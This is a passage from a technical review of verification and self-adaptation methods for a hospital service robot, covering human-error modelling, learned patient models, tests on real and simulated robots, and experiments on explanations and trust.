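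PDPᵢⱼ(s, x) is the predicted chance that example s meets requirement i when factor j has the value x. A speed with predicted chances of 0.9 and 0.8 for two requirements scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a speed with chances of 0.99 and 0.1 scores only 0.099. The score therefore penalises any setting that sacrifices one requirement for another, but it isn't the true chance of meeting all the requirements, because they may depend on each other. XDA-II also ranks the controllable factors by their importance to each requirement.

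During the mission, the search has two phases. In the *climbing* phase, XDA-II finds the ten training examples most similar to the current situation. For each one, it identifies the requirement with the lowest predicted chance of being met and sets the most important factor for that requirement to its highest-scoring value. It then moves to the nearest similar example and repeats this with the remaining factors. On the ward, examples similar to a situation with an inattentive patient would often involve inattentive patients too, so using their individual curves instead of averages would make the software less likely to choose settings that only help attentive patients.

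The climbing phase can produce safe but useless answers. A rescue robot can keep its distance from people by stopping, but then it won't find anyone. In the *descending* phase, XDA-II moves each factor in small steps towards an ideal value that engineers have chosen, such as full speed. It starts with the least important factors and stops before any requirement's predicted chance of being met falls below a threshold, which was 0.8 in the experiments. This makes the robot more useful but can use up the safety margin for prediction errors.

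Negri and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, each in two versions:

| System | Requirements | Factors | Controllable factors in each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with automated emergency braking | 3 | 6 | 1 and 2 |
| Search-and-rescue robot | 4 | 9 | 4 and 8 |
| Team of surveying drones | 12 | 7 | 3 and 6 |

For each version, the evaluation started from 200 situations that violated at least one requirement. It compared XDA-II with random search, its predecessor XDA, and two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-III and FITEST, which treat the predictor as a black box.

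XDA-II was much faster than every method except random search. Its median planning time stayed below one second for all six test cases. XDA's highest median was ten seconds, and the highest medians for NSGA-III and FITEST were more than 100 seconds. For the rescue robot with eight controllable factors, NSGA-III exceeded the resource limits and produced no answer.

In simulation, the changes XDA-II chose succeeded about as often as those chosen by the two evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-III and FITEST. XDA-II did better than its predecessor on the harder cases, by up to 9.8% on average. It generally stayed closer to the engineers' ideal values than the other methods, although FITEST did better for the drones with six controllable factors.

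The harder versions are more useful as tests of speed than as models of real machines. The rescue robot has nine factors in both versions. Five of them are conditions it would normally observe but not control: its power level, the smoke, and the size, distance and firmness of obstacles. A version with eight controllable factors has to assume the robot can adjust four of those five.

Preparing the curves took up to about 80 seconds. Ranking the factors with SHAP, a method based on game theory, took around 5,000 seconds when the predictor was a neural network, whereas permutation importance took no more than about ten seconds. The resulting decisions were almost identical, so there seems little reason to use the slower method.

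XDA-II searches faster but still relies on an imperfect predictor, so it can also choose configurations that the predictor overrates. Negri and colleagues note that it may work less well when the similar examples differ significantly from the current situation, and that the predictors need retraining if the environment changes. VAI's background checks could in principle help with the retraining, but the researchers haven't tested VAI and XDA-II together, and XDA-II's experiments didn't include the hospital mission.

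### When the check comes too late

AdaptEASE and VAI apply a change and check it afterwards. This keeps the robot responsive, but a bad change may affect someone before the check finishes.

How much this matters depends on the speed of the check and the kind of change. Suppose the software raises the fatigue limit from 0.6 to 0.8 for an elderly, sick patient whose fatigue has just reached 0.6. At the rate of 0.0047 per second estimated earlier, the patient would reach 0.8 after about two and a half minutes of walking. A check that takes 16 seconds would finish with the patient at about 0.63, early enough for someone to intervene. A check that takes 436 seconds, the average in the first EASE experiments, would finish long after the patient reached the new limit. Even if the software then restored the old limit immediately, the patient would need time to recover.

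A quick check also has to lead to a quick response. When VAI finds that a change has failed, it starts repairing the predictor, but its design has no separate step for undoing the change. The mission may therefore continue in the bad configuration until the repair is complete and the loop plans again. Returning to the previous configuration may not help, because the software left it expecting a failure there too. It might be safer to stop the robot near the patient and call a nurse. Benecchi and colleagues list runtime assurance, meaning safeguards during operation, as future work.

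VAI only evaluates configurations that the planner has chosen, so it misses some of the predictor's errors. If the predictor wrongly classifies the current configuration as safe, the planner doesn't start, nothing is verified, and the mission can fail without triggering a repair. VAI also misses good configurations that the predictor underrates, because the search avoids them. A hospital could catch some of these errors by having the model checker also evaluate a random sample of ordinary missions.

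When a change isn't urgent, the software could check its options before acting. For instance, while the patient rests in the waiting room, the planner could send its five best options to the model checker, which would evaluate them one by one in about 80 seconds. The software would then choose using the model checker's estimates, which would avoid most of the error caused by the predictor overrating options.

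A check before the change would still miss a fault in the model itself. If VAI's model still uses the 2023 fatigue equations, which leave out walking speed, making the patient walk faster could appear to improve both objectives. The planner could then choose a faster pace for a frail patient, and the change would pass the check.

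## Uncertainty about human behaviour

The fatigue equations are only one way in which the modelled patient can differ from a real one. People on the ward are hard to predict for several reasons, and EASE deals with some of them much better than others:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | How EASE deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within a known model | A patient who obeys 95% of prompts happens to ignore the next one | Well, by simulating many runs |
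| Unknown parameter values | Nobody knows whether this patient obeys 95% of prompts or 85% | Partly, by letting the user choose among three profiles |
| Behaviour the model leaves out | The patient sits down or walks to the wrong room | Only if engineers extend the model |
| Reactions to the robot or its explanations | The patient stops following after the robot takes a wrong turn | Not at all, because the profile stays fixed |

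A nominal patient, who obeys 95% of prompts, has about a 60% chance of obeying ten in a row, but one who obeys 85% has about a 20% chance. If a mission depends on ten obeyed prompts and the modeller enters 95% for both patients, the model checker will return an interval around 60% for both, however many runs it does.

### People who make mistakes

*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) adds a wider range of human mistakes to the ward model. It starts from a taxonomy by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who separates an error's *phenotype*, what the person visibly does, from its *genotype*, the mental process behind it. The study models only phenotypes, so it does not distinguish a patient who fails to set off because they forgot the instruction from one who never heard it.

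Hollnagel lists eight: repeating an action, swapping two actions, omitting one, acting late, acting early, substituting an equivalent action, inserting a harmless extra one, and doing something that wrecks the plan. The study covers six of them. It leaves out repetition because someone who is already walking can't start walking again, and substitution because the model has no interchangeable actions, such as sitting instead of standing. Five additions to a person's automaton produce the errors:

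- *Heed/Ignore.* The person ignores an instruction. If they obey with probability p, they ignore k instructions in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.
- *Free Will.* The person starts or stops without an instruction, as in the original model. With random numbers between 0 and M and a threshold of H, the chance is 1 − H/M per draw.
- *Timer Expired.* The person takes so long over their part of the task that the robot treats them as unresponsive. For a walk, the limit is the expected walking time multiplied by 1 + δ. A doctor with 28 metres to cover at 1.4 metres per second needs 20 seconds, so with δ = 0.5 the robot waits for 30.
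- *Safety Violation.* Someone who has slowed down because they were too close to the robot speeds up again too early. The probability that they do so within t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is a rate that the designer sets.
- *Critical Status.* The person faints or has a similar accident. The risk rises with fatigue.

Each error can have a negligible, ordinary or critical likelihood. Trying every possible value would have taken too long, so Lestingi and colleagues combined these levels into nine profiles. A "normal" person has the ordinary level for every error, an "inattentive" one has the critical level for ignoring instructions, and a "busy" one has the critical level for both unprompted actions and long delays. The researchers had no suitable data on real people, so they chose the underlying values arbitrarily.

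They tested the profiles on three simulated missions, one almost identical to the hospital mission. They set each time limit so that a mission without human errors would get the highest result Uppaal could give with their settings, an interval of 95 to 100%. They then changed one person's profile at a time. The table shows some of the estimates, each with a margin of five percentage points.

| Mission and time limit | Change | Estimated chance of success |
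|---|---|---|
| One patient, one doctor, 700 s | Everyone normal | about 80% |
| | Patient inattentive | about 55% |
| | Patient at critical risk of an accident | about 25% |
| Two patients, two doctors, 1,500 s | Everyone normal | about 80% |
| | Elderly, sick patient at critical risk of an accident | just over 10% |
| | Doctor awaiting a delivery is busy | about 75% |
| Ward emergency, 600 s | Everyone normal | about 90% |

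Even ordinary errors therefore had a noticeable effect. The paper reports a "50% drop" in the first mission for a busy doctor who leads the robot. It doesn't specify whether this is a drop by half, from 80% to 40%, or by 50 percentage points, to 30%.

The effect of a profile depends on the person's role. Being busy made little difference for the doctor awaiting a delivery, because the robot went to wherever the doctor had moved. For the doctor who led the robot in the same mission, the reported drop was 70%. In the emergency, mistakes by the doctor who races the robot to a medical kit hardly affected the result, because they helped the robot win. Inexperience mattered little for doctors who led the robot, since they walk much faster than its top speed of 0.26 metres per second and rarely get too close to it. But it cut the chance of success by more than 70% for the doctor who worked beside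 the robot in the emergency.

These comparisons between roles are the most useful results, because they apply the same arbitrary values to different people. The comparison between accidents and inattention is weaker. A fall from 80% to 25% implies that the extra accidents ruin about two-thirds of the missions that would otherwise succeed, which is hard to imagine on a working ward. With a more realistic accident rate, inattention might be the bigger problem.

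The 39 experiments took about five hours in total. They didn't include combinations such as an inattentive patient with a busy doctor, whose delays would count against the same time limit. The model also doesn't make tired people more likely to ignore a prompt, although Lestingi and colleagues cite evidence that fatigue affects human reliability.

### Learning behaviour from recordings

Designers can only add the errors they think of. In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi present L∗SHA, an algorithm that learns a new automaton from recorded missions. Their original model of a person covered only standing and walking, whereas a real doctor might also run, sit or carry something heavy.

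L∗SHA uses two kinds of record from each mission: the sequence of the person's actions and their fatigue signal. One part of the program, the *learner*, builds a draft automaton. Another part, the *teacher*, stores the recordings and answers four types of query:

1. *Which curve describes the person's fatigue after these actions?* The teacher compares the signal with a fixed set of curves and chooses the best fit. The comparison allows for parts of the signal being stretched or compressed in time.
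2. *Are the rates new?* The teacher tests whether the observed fatigue or recovery rates match a distribution it has already identified. If they don't, it identifies a new one.
3. *Can the system supply more recordings?* The teacher submits this query itself when it has too few examples for the test.
4. *Does any recording contradict the draft?* If one does, the learner starts another round. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

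The second query determines whether two behaviours differ. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each sample at or below x. Suppose there are 50 recovery rates for standing and 50 for sitting. If 80% of the standing rates are at or below 0.005 per second but only 30% of the sitting rates are, D is at least 0.5. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.27 less than 5% of the time, so the algorithm would treat sitting as a separate behaviour. With 500 rates in each sample, the cutoff would be only about 0.09. The algorithm can therefore miss real differences when samples are small, and add locations for differences that don't matter when samples are very large.

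Since the automaton distinguishes behaviours by their effect on fatigue, running has its own rate. This partly corrects the original model's omission of walking speed. But a patient who walks to the wrong room tires in the same way as one who walks to the right room, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Rare behaviour is also difficult to learn, because nobody can make patients perform a particular sequence of actions on demand, and L∗SHA has to pause until someone happens to do it. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) avoids this by learning from a simulated driver built with ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. The learning program can put this driver in rare or dangerous situations that are missing from field data, although the learned model will include any mistakes in the simulated driver.

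### How much data L∗SHA needed and how well it did

The researchers trained L∗SHA on 5,407 simulated missions of about 340 seconds each, or about 511 hours in total. They equate this with 21 workdays of non-stop operation, which assumes 24-hour days. A robot that worked eight hours a day would need 64 days. Learning took about 37 minutes and produced an automaton with five times as many locations.

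Lestingi and colleagues then compared predictions with 500 runs of five other missions, in which a person controlled the actions of the simulated patients and doctors. These are the results at the longest time limit for each mission:

| Mission | Original model | Learned model | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient and doctor, version 1 | 95% | 79% | 74% |
| One patient and doctor, version 2 | 95% | 75% | 81% |
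| Two patients and two doctors | 94% | 74% | 80% |
| Two robots and three people, version 1 | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| Two robots and three people, version 2 | 91% | 81% | 80% |

The average error fell from about 13 percentage points to about 4. The paper reports larger improvements for some shorter time limits because it divides each error by the observed success rate. In one case, the observed rate was 5% and the estimate changed from 6.5% to 5%, so the error fell by 30 percentage points on the paper's measure. The estimate itself changed by only 1.5 points, well within the model checker's five-point margin.

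Fatigue estimates improved for 11 of the 14 people. The original model underestimated every patient's maximum fatigue and the learned model overestimated it, which is the safer mistake for a frail patient. In one mission, the original model estimated 20%, the learned model estimated 38%, and the observed value was 31%.

Model checking these missions also took about 2 to 3.5 times as long with the larger automaton. If EASE slowed down as much, checking 600 configurations would take two to three weeks instead of the 6.5 days it took.

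Automated avatars produced the training data, so L∗SHA could only recover behaviour that the researchers had programmed. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm works on recordings, but little evidence of what real patients do. L∗SHA also doesn't yet learn how likely each action is. It can learn that patients sometimes sit down, but a hospital would still have to find out how often they do so and how often they obey.

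### Other ways to model a person

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, review models of people with a focus on aviation. Many of the same approaches could represent a patient who stops in the corridor:

| Type of model | Why the patient stops | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | A conversation distracts them and they forget the instruction | Represents the causes of errors | Complex and hard to verify |
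| Task-based | They leave out a step of "follow the robot" | Makes the expected actions explicit | Engineers have to describe each task |
| Stochastic, such as "free will" | A random number reaches a threshold | Easy to build and simulate | May not carry over to other tasks |
| Data-driven | Recorded patients stopped in similar situations | Reflects observed behaviour | Needs many relevant recordings |

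The categories overlap. L∗SHA learns a stochastic model from data. The error study combines random draws with a task model, because it defines each mistake as a departure from a planned sequence of actions.

In cognitive models, errors can arise from the simulated thinking, so researchers don't have to add each one by hand. But Wang and Pinto find that these models take considerable expert knowledge to build and tend to be brittle. Task models break an activity down into smaller actions, which suits formal verification. Even so, of the formal models that Wang and Pinto compare, only one handles both timing and probability.

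The hospital mission needs both, so a random draw is a reasonable way to estimate its chance of success. It is less useful for deciding how to improve the robot. For example, the free-will model can't predict whether a louder voice would help, because it doesn't represent hearing or attention. Someone would have to guess the new probability of obeying and enter it by hand.

### Measuring a patient's attention

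EASE's prediction can depend on whether a person's profile is "nominal" or "inattentive", but no sensor measures attention directly. Wang and Pinto call qualities such as vigilance, workload and trust *hidden states*, and note that they are hard to define precisely or measure directly. Researchers assess workload using task performance, self-ratings and physical signs such as heart rate and pupil response, but these measures can give conflicting results. Vigilance also declines over time. A patient may be focused at the entrance and inattentive after 20 minutes in the waiting room, but EASE gives them one profile for the whole mission.

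The robot's own records may be the most practical source. Bayes' rule gives a way to carry out Bersani and colleagues' suggestion of inferring attention from ignored instructions:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the response under profile A / probability under profile B)

The published probabilities of obeying a prompt are 0.99 for focused patients and 0.95 for nominal patients, so each obeyed prompt multiplies the odds that the patient is focused by about 1.04. Starting from even odds, the robot would need 72 obeyed prompts in a row to be 95% sure that the patient is focused, probably far more than one mission provides. However, the distinction between focused and nominal patients made almost no difference to the average predictions.

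Inattentive patients should be easier to identify. The probability that they obey a prompt is unpublished, but suppose it is 0.7. An inattentive patient is then six times as likely to ignore a prompt as a nominal one (0.30 against 0.05). If 5% of patients are inattentive and the rest are nominal, two ignored prompts in a row raise the probability that a patient is inattentive from 5% to 65%. The hospital could start with the usual mix of patients and update each patient's profile during the first escort. However, this calculation assumes that the patient received the prompts, and a broken loudspeaker would produce the same record.

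Another option is to replace the three profiles with a range. In the ten-prompt example, a probability of obeying between 85 and 99% gives a chance of success between 20 and 90%. A range this wide is inconvenient for the doctor, but it correctly reflects that the outcome depends on the patient. If more obedience always helps, checking only the two ends of the range is enough. Such a consistent effect isn't guaranteed for every kind of behaviour. In the race example, the doctor's mistakes helped the robot win.

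Four uncertain parameters, each with a low and a high value, give 16 combinations. The model checker would take 436 seconds for each, or almost two hours in total. EASE could instead include these parameters as factors when it trains the predictor, which could then evaluate all 16 combinations almost instantly.

### The patients a ward actually sees

Uniform sampling helps with training but overrepresents rare types of patient. Across the nine combinations of attention and health in the earlier results, the average predicted score for success is about 0.36. In a ward where 10% of patients are inattentive and the rest are split equally between focused and nominal, and where 60% are healthy, 30% sick and 10% unsteady, the average would rise to about 0.61 if attention and health are unrelated.

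They may well be related, since an illness can affect both balance and concentration. If the inattentive patients and the unsteady patients were the same people, the average would be about 0.67. EASE samples each factor independently, so its sample doesn't contain such patterns. The hospital could correct the average by giving each configuration the weight

w = frequency on the ward / frequency in the sample

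For this it would need to know how often the combinations occur, and not just each factor separately.

The mix of patients also affects which factors appear important. *Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output depends on each input. One common measure is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the outcome and X is the factor. S is the share of the variation in Y that disappears, on average, once X is known. If a fraction q of patients are inattentive and their average outcome differs from everyone else's by d, the top of this fraction is q(1 − q)d². Reducing q from one-third to 5% cuts it by almost 80%. Attention would then explain much less of the variation between missions, although it would matter just as much to each inattentive patient.

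Sensitivity analysis can also show which uncertain values are worth measuring. If a large change in the recovery rate hardly affects the mission, the hospital needs only a rough estimate. The error study used a simple form of this analysis, changing one profile at a time. Changing several together would reveal combinations that are worse than their separate effects suggest.

### When people react to the robot

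What the robot does can change how a person behaves. Wang and Pinto describe experiments in which temporary automation errors reduced people's trust, even though the errors had no long-term effect on the system. Other research found that people missed more automation failures when the automation was more reliable. A patient may follow the robot less readily after seeing it take a wrong turn, and a doctor may stop checking its predictions once a hundred have been correct.

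Engineers could add trust to the ward model as a variable that falls after an error and affects the probability that a person obeys. Wang and Pinto found many conceptual models of trust in automation but few that a computer can run. The hospital would also have to work out how far trust falls after a wrong turn and how quickly it returns.

Explanations are supposed to change behaviour, which complicates learning from real missions. Suppose EASE predicts 100 failures, and doctors use the explanations to rescue 60 of the missions. The records will make the predictor look wrong about those 60. If the hospital then retrains it on the original configurations and the final outcomes, the new predictor will classify many risky configurations as safe. It will give fewer warnings, and doctors will rescue fewer missions. To avoid this, the hospital would have to record which explanations doctors saw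 and what they changed, and pair each outcome with the configuration after the change.

### Whether a robot can trust a patient

Research on trust in automation mostly concerns people's trust in machines, and Bersani and colleagues left machines' trust in people for later work. The robot relies on the patient, since it can't complete an escort if they don't follow. It is debatable whether a robot can have an attitude or be vulnerable, as Lee and See's definition of trust requires, but engineers can still ask how far the robot's plan should depend on a particular person.

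The Timer Expired rule is crude because the robot depends on the doctor completely for 30 seconds and then not at all. The robot could respond more gradually if it had an estimate of how likely a person is to do their part. It could escort a patient who nearly always follows, check more often on one who sometimes stops, and call a nurse for one who rarely follows.

A single estimate doesn't capture the reason for the patient's behaviour, though. A patient who didn't hear the prompt needs a louder one, an exhausted patient needs a chair, and a patient who doesn't want to go needs a conversation with a member of staff. To choose between these responses, the robot would need some representation of what the patient knows and wants.

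Wang and Pinto argue that models of people working with autonomous systems should include what each side knows and believes about the other. *Epistemic logic* can express statements such as "the robot believes the patient doesn't know that it has called them". In standard epistemic logic, people know every logical consequence of what they know, which is unrealistic. Wang and Pinto also warn that combining knowledge with time and probability leads to intractable verification problems.

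A rating based on past obedience would be easier to build, but staff would need to be able to see and correct it. Otherwise a patient with poor hearing could get a low rating at every visit.

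## Tests against real robots and real people

Several approximations separate the ward from a doctor's decision. The formal model represents the ward, the model checker estimates how that model behaves, the predictor imitates the model checker, and LIME approximates the predictor. The doctor then has to understand the explanation and act on it. An error at any step can spoil the decision, but each published result covers only one step:

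| Step | Published test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ward to formal model | Missions with a real robot and simulated people | Success rates within 6.7 percentage points of the estimates |
| Formal model to estimate | Statistical theory | A margin of 5 points at a stated confidence level |
| Estimate to predictor | About 500 new configurations | The same label for 95% |
| Predictor to explanation | A few plots that the researchers inspected | No measured accuracy |
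| Explanation to decision | The researchers' own judgement | No data from doctors or patients |

The 95% agreement between predictor and model checker doesn't measure accuracy on real missions, because the predictor also learns any errors in the model of the ward, and these don't lower the agreement.

If the model checker's label is right for 80% of the missions on a real ward, a predictor that reproduces 95% of those labels will be right for between 75% and 85% of the missions, depending on how many of the labels it fails to reproduce were wrong. A perfect copy of the model checker would be right for 80%. Once a predictor reproduces nearly all the labels, a hospital therefore gains more from a better model than from a better predictor.

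### Turning the automata into robot code

To compare the model with a working system, engineers need a robot that follows the same rules. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, translate the automata into programs for ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which programs exchange messages over named topics. The translation uses four patterns:

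- *Commands.* Where the orchestrator's automaton sends an event, its program publishes a message, and the robot's program responds by starting or stopping.
- *Unprompted changes.* Where an automaton changes location because a condition holds, the program has an if-then statement with the same condition.
- *Sensor readings.* While a person is walking or the robot is driving, the program publishes their latest readings at fixed intervals.
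- *Monitoring.* The orchestrator's program waits, checks the readings against its rules, sends any necessary commands and repeats.

These programs determine when the robot moves and stops. The manufacturer's software still has to plan its path and control its wheels.

Lestingi and colleagues tested the programs entirely in simulation. The robot worked in a T-shaped hospital corridor, where it led one person to an item and then followed a doctor to some tools. A real user directed the simulated people. The researchers ran each set-up about 100 times, which they count as a week's work for a robot that serves 40 people a day.

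With two young, healthy people and a time limit of 70 seconds, the mission succeeded in 96.1% of runs when the battery started at 30% and in 94.5% when it started at 90%. With one elderly, healthy person and one young, sick person, and a limit of 80 seconds, every run succeeded. The model checker had computed an interval of 90 to 100% for the probability of success in all three cases. On average, the fatigue estimates were off by 5.35% and the battery estimates by 0.13%.

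This was an easy test of the success estimates. The researchers had used sample runs to set time limits that the missions would normally meet, so any observed rate above 90% would have agreed with the model. A harder test would include missions that often fail, because an error in the model's timing would then change the success rate much more.

The researchers learned more about the model's gaps by causing failures on purpose. In one run, the user made the doctor wait about 270 seconds before setting off, and the robot's battery ran out before the mission ended. In another, the sick person left the direct route and kept walking for about 450 seconds until they were exhausted. The model checker had estimated at least a 90% chance of success for this mission because people in the model never leave the planned route.

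An analyst can deal with the first failure by starting with a fuller battery. The second requires someone trained in formal modelling to add wandering to the model. Lestingi and colleagues make this distinction and propose refining the model automatically from logs of real missions. They also acknowledge that a real corridor could produce events missing from their simulation.

The experiments were mainly meant to check the translation, and they are good evidence that it works. They are weak evidence about patients because the programs and the model share the same rules.

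### A real robot with simulated people

The 2023 study by Lestingi and colleagues used a real TurtleBot3 on one floor of a university building in Milan. The people existed only in a simulated copy of the floor, where a simulated robot copied the real one's movements. The real robot reacted to the simulated person's position. The data for the simulated people's fatigue came from recorded muscle signals.

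The researchers carried out 337 runs, which took about 64 hours including resets and recharging. In 110 runs, the robot led a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard. In 120, it followed an elderly, sick person along the same route. In the other 107, the robot's battery was almost empty when it tried to lead someone. The table shows some of the results.

| Scenario | Time limit | Estimated success | Observed success |
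|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads young, healthy person | 75 s | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| | 50 s | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| | 40 s | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| | 34 s | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| Robot follows elderly, sick person | 50 s | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| | 38 s | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| | 35 s | 40.9% | 39.5% |
| | 33 s | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Robot has almost no charge | 150 s | 0% | 0% |

(Each percentage for the first two scenarios is the middle of a confidence interval.)

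The largest difference was 6.7 percentage points, for the young person with a limit of 40 seconds. The observed rate for that case had a margin of 10 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. With a margin that wide, a moderate error in the model could also go undetected.

The shorter time limits make this a much better test than the 2021 one. For the elderly person, the estimated chance of success rises by about 27 percentage points between 35 and 38 seconds, so if the model's timing had been wrong by several seconds, the observed rates would have been very different from the estimates. However, the researchers reused the same runs for every time limit, so the rows for each scenario aren't separate experiments.

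The model also predicted the robot's battery to within 0.54% over a full cycle of discharging and recharging. In the low-battery scenario, the robot needed about three and a half minutes to reach its charger but had only two and a half minutes of power left. The model checker predicted that every mission would fail, and all 107 did.

Estimates of maximum fatigue had relative errors of at most 1.75% for the young person and 8.6% for the elderly one. In the worst case, the estimate was 0.176 on the fatigue scale and the observed value was 0.162. But the researchers had generated the simulated people's behaviour from the same automata they were testing, so close agreement was likely even if real patients behave quite differently. Lestingi and colleagues warn that the results aren't conclusive proof that the model captures human behaviour.

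In the L∗SHA experiments, the original model's success estimates were wrong by about 13 percentage points on average when simulated people could also do things that the model left out. The error for real patients could be smaller or larger.

The physical runs also did not cover the speeds in EASE's configurations, which range from 30 to 100 centimetres per second, because a TurtleBot3 of this type can travel at 26 at most. They therefore did not test the slow robot at 40 centimetres per second or the fast one at 85. A larger, faster machine would accelerate and brake differently and use more power.

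Lestingi and colleagues also tried three longer missions, including one almost identical to the hospital mission. They ran each only five times:

| Mission | Time limit | Estimated success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient and one doctor, version 1 | 350 s | 70.6% | 60% |
| One patient and one doctor, version 2 | 450 s | 59.7% | 50% |
| Two patients and two doctors | 1,400 s | 79.2% | 80% |

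With three successes in five runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval extends from 15% to 95%, so almost any estimate would fit. The 50% reported for the second version can't come from five runs, so either the rate or the number of runs in the paper must be wrong. Fatigue errors ranged from about 5% to 16%. The researchers say that, with so few runs, these errors don't indicate a fault in the model. For the same reason, the close match for the third mission doesn't confirm the model.

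In the third mission, an elderly, sick patient reached an estimated maximum fatigue of 60%. The researchers changed the order of services so that this patient could rest longer, and the estimate fell to 38%. They checked this improvement only with the model checker and report no robot runs with the new order. The predicted improvement would be one of the most useful results to test for a hospital, because staff care more about whether a change helps than about the exact fatigue level beforehand.

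### Limits of the later studies

The 2023 architecture paper by Bersani and colleagues cites this robot study for the model's accuracy in a "real-world deployment". The phrase is fair for the robot but misleading for the patients and doctors. Bersani and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, which come from one hospital mission, and say that other domains need further experiments. They also judged the explanations themselves, and plan to ask real stakeholders to rate them.

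Ratings would help, but they wouldn't show whether doctors make better decisions. A doctor might give top marks to a clear plot that shows the patient's age as the problem, but not know what to do about it. Or the doctor might understand the plot perfectly and change the walking speed, but the mission could still fail because the model was wrong.

Another limit of VAI is that Benecchi and colleagues assume its reference model matches the real system. They say they don't address differences between the two.

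If that assumption is false, a successful repair can make the predictor less accurate in practice. Suppose a change has a 70% chance of success on the ward, but the reference model estimates 92% and the predictor estimates 80%. VAI would move the predictor towards 92%. If the predictor reached 92%, its measured error would fall from 12 points to zero, but its real error would rise from 10 points to 22.

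### Keeping the model in step with the ward

As a remedy, Benecchi and colleagues propose a *digital shadow*, a model that software continuously updates with observations from the real system. The ward's shadow would use data from completed missions, such as walking speeds, rest times and responses to prompts.

For example, suppose the model assumes that nominal patients obey 95% of prompts, but they obeyed only 900 of the last 1,000. The software would lower the probability to 90%, which reduces the chance that a patient obeys ten prompts in a row from 60% to 35%, so many configurations might change from success to failure. The hospital would then have to repeat the model checking and retrain the predictor, unless the probability of obeying was already one of the predictor's inputs. If the model checking takes as long as it did in the architecture study, the predictor could lag behind the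 shadow by about a week after every major update.

Updating probabilities is also easier than finding missing behaviour. If patients sometimes wander off but the model doesn't include wandering, the software might attribute the delay to slow walking. The model's average mission time could then look right even though the cause was wrong, and the software's explanation would lead the doctor to walk more slowly with a patient who needed directions. The hospital would need to look for missions that the model can't reproduce and ask staff what happened, or use an algorithm such as L∗SHA to add new behaviour to the model.

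Patients with rare combinations of traits are another difficulty. If 10% of patients are inattentive, 10% are unsteady and the two traits are unrelated, only about ten in 1,000 patients will have both. The shadow would have far less information about these patients than about everyone else, although they may most need a reliable forecast.

Whatever the update method, the hospital should test the new model on later missions, since a model can fit the records used to update it and still predict new missions badly. The hospital should also keep old versions so that engineers can check whether an update improved the forecasts.

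### What happens when people receive explanations

There is some experimental evidence on the final step, from explanation to decision, although it comes from a computer game. In 2021, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, reported two experiments with teams of one person and one simulated robot in Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build things. The robot followed a decision tree that the researchers had written by hand. They compared three conditions:

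- *No explanation.* People saw the robot's view of the game but received no information about its rules.
- *Status.* They also saw a short phrase giving the output of the robot's rules.
- *Decision tree.* They saw the rules themselves, with the active branches highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play in all three conditions. The researchers paused the recordings every two minutes and asked multiple-choice questions about the robot. Explanations didn't help people perceive what was happening, probably because they could already see it. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the robot's decisions. Only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of what the robot would do next.

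The second experiment tested whether this understanding helped people do a task. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, each worked with the robot to build a house of 89 objects three times, once in each condition. The robot could gather materials and make some parts, but only the person could build. The researchers measured how long each team took and gave people questionnaires about trust, teamwork and workload.

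The results depended on how quickly people had first built the house alone. The 13 slower builders, whom the researchers call novices, finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. The 17 faster builders, or experts, took significantly longer when they had explanations. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about their behaviour as well as its rules for choosing actions.

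Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so paying attention to the explanation hindered them more than it helped. The same might be true of a doctor who has worked with the hospital robot for months. A new nurse might benefit from a short message such as "the patient is likely to tire before the last escort", but not from a plot of seven weights.

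In questionnaires, people rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, although the tree made nobody significantly faster. They also trusted it more when the display showed only the robot's rules for its own actions. Paleja and colleagues do not report a significant effect on workload.

These results warrant some caution because both groups were small, and the researchers divided people into novices and experts only after finding two clusters in the build times. The participants were 18 to 23 years old and were playing a game, where a slow build doesn't affect a frail patient. The explanations also came directly from the decision tree that controlled the robot, so they were accurate. LIME explains a forecast, and its explanations can be wrong in ways that the decision tree's couldn't.

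Each session also covered only a short period of teamwork. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) examines repeated interactions between people and machine-learning teammates and concludes that current methods don't support collaboration as fully as they could. Repetition matters in a hospital because staff might learn to read an explanation faster or stop reading it once they know what it usually contains.

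### Measuring warranted trust

The trust result in the Minecraft experiment is also hard to interpret because the researchers told people they were playing with three different robots, but all three had the same program. People's trust therefore changed although the robot's ability didn't. The decision tree may have helped them recognise a good teammate they had underestimated, or it may simply have looked impressive. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to test a bad robot as well as a good one.

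A study of the hospital robot could present doctors with missions that have a high chance of success, such as 90%, and missions that have a low one, such as 20%. Each doctor decides whether to rely on the robot or make other arrangements. A simple measure of how well reliance follows the robot's ability is

D = P(rely | high chance) − P(rely | low chance)

If D is 1, doctors rely on the robot in every good mission and never in a bad one. If D is 0, their reliance has nothing to do with its chance of success. The following numbers are invented to show why average trust isn't enough:

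| Information | Rely when chance is high | Rely when chance is low | D |
|---|---|---|---|
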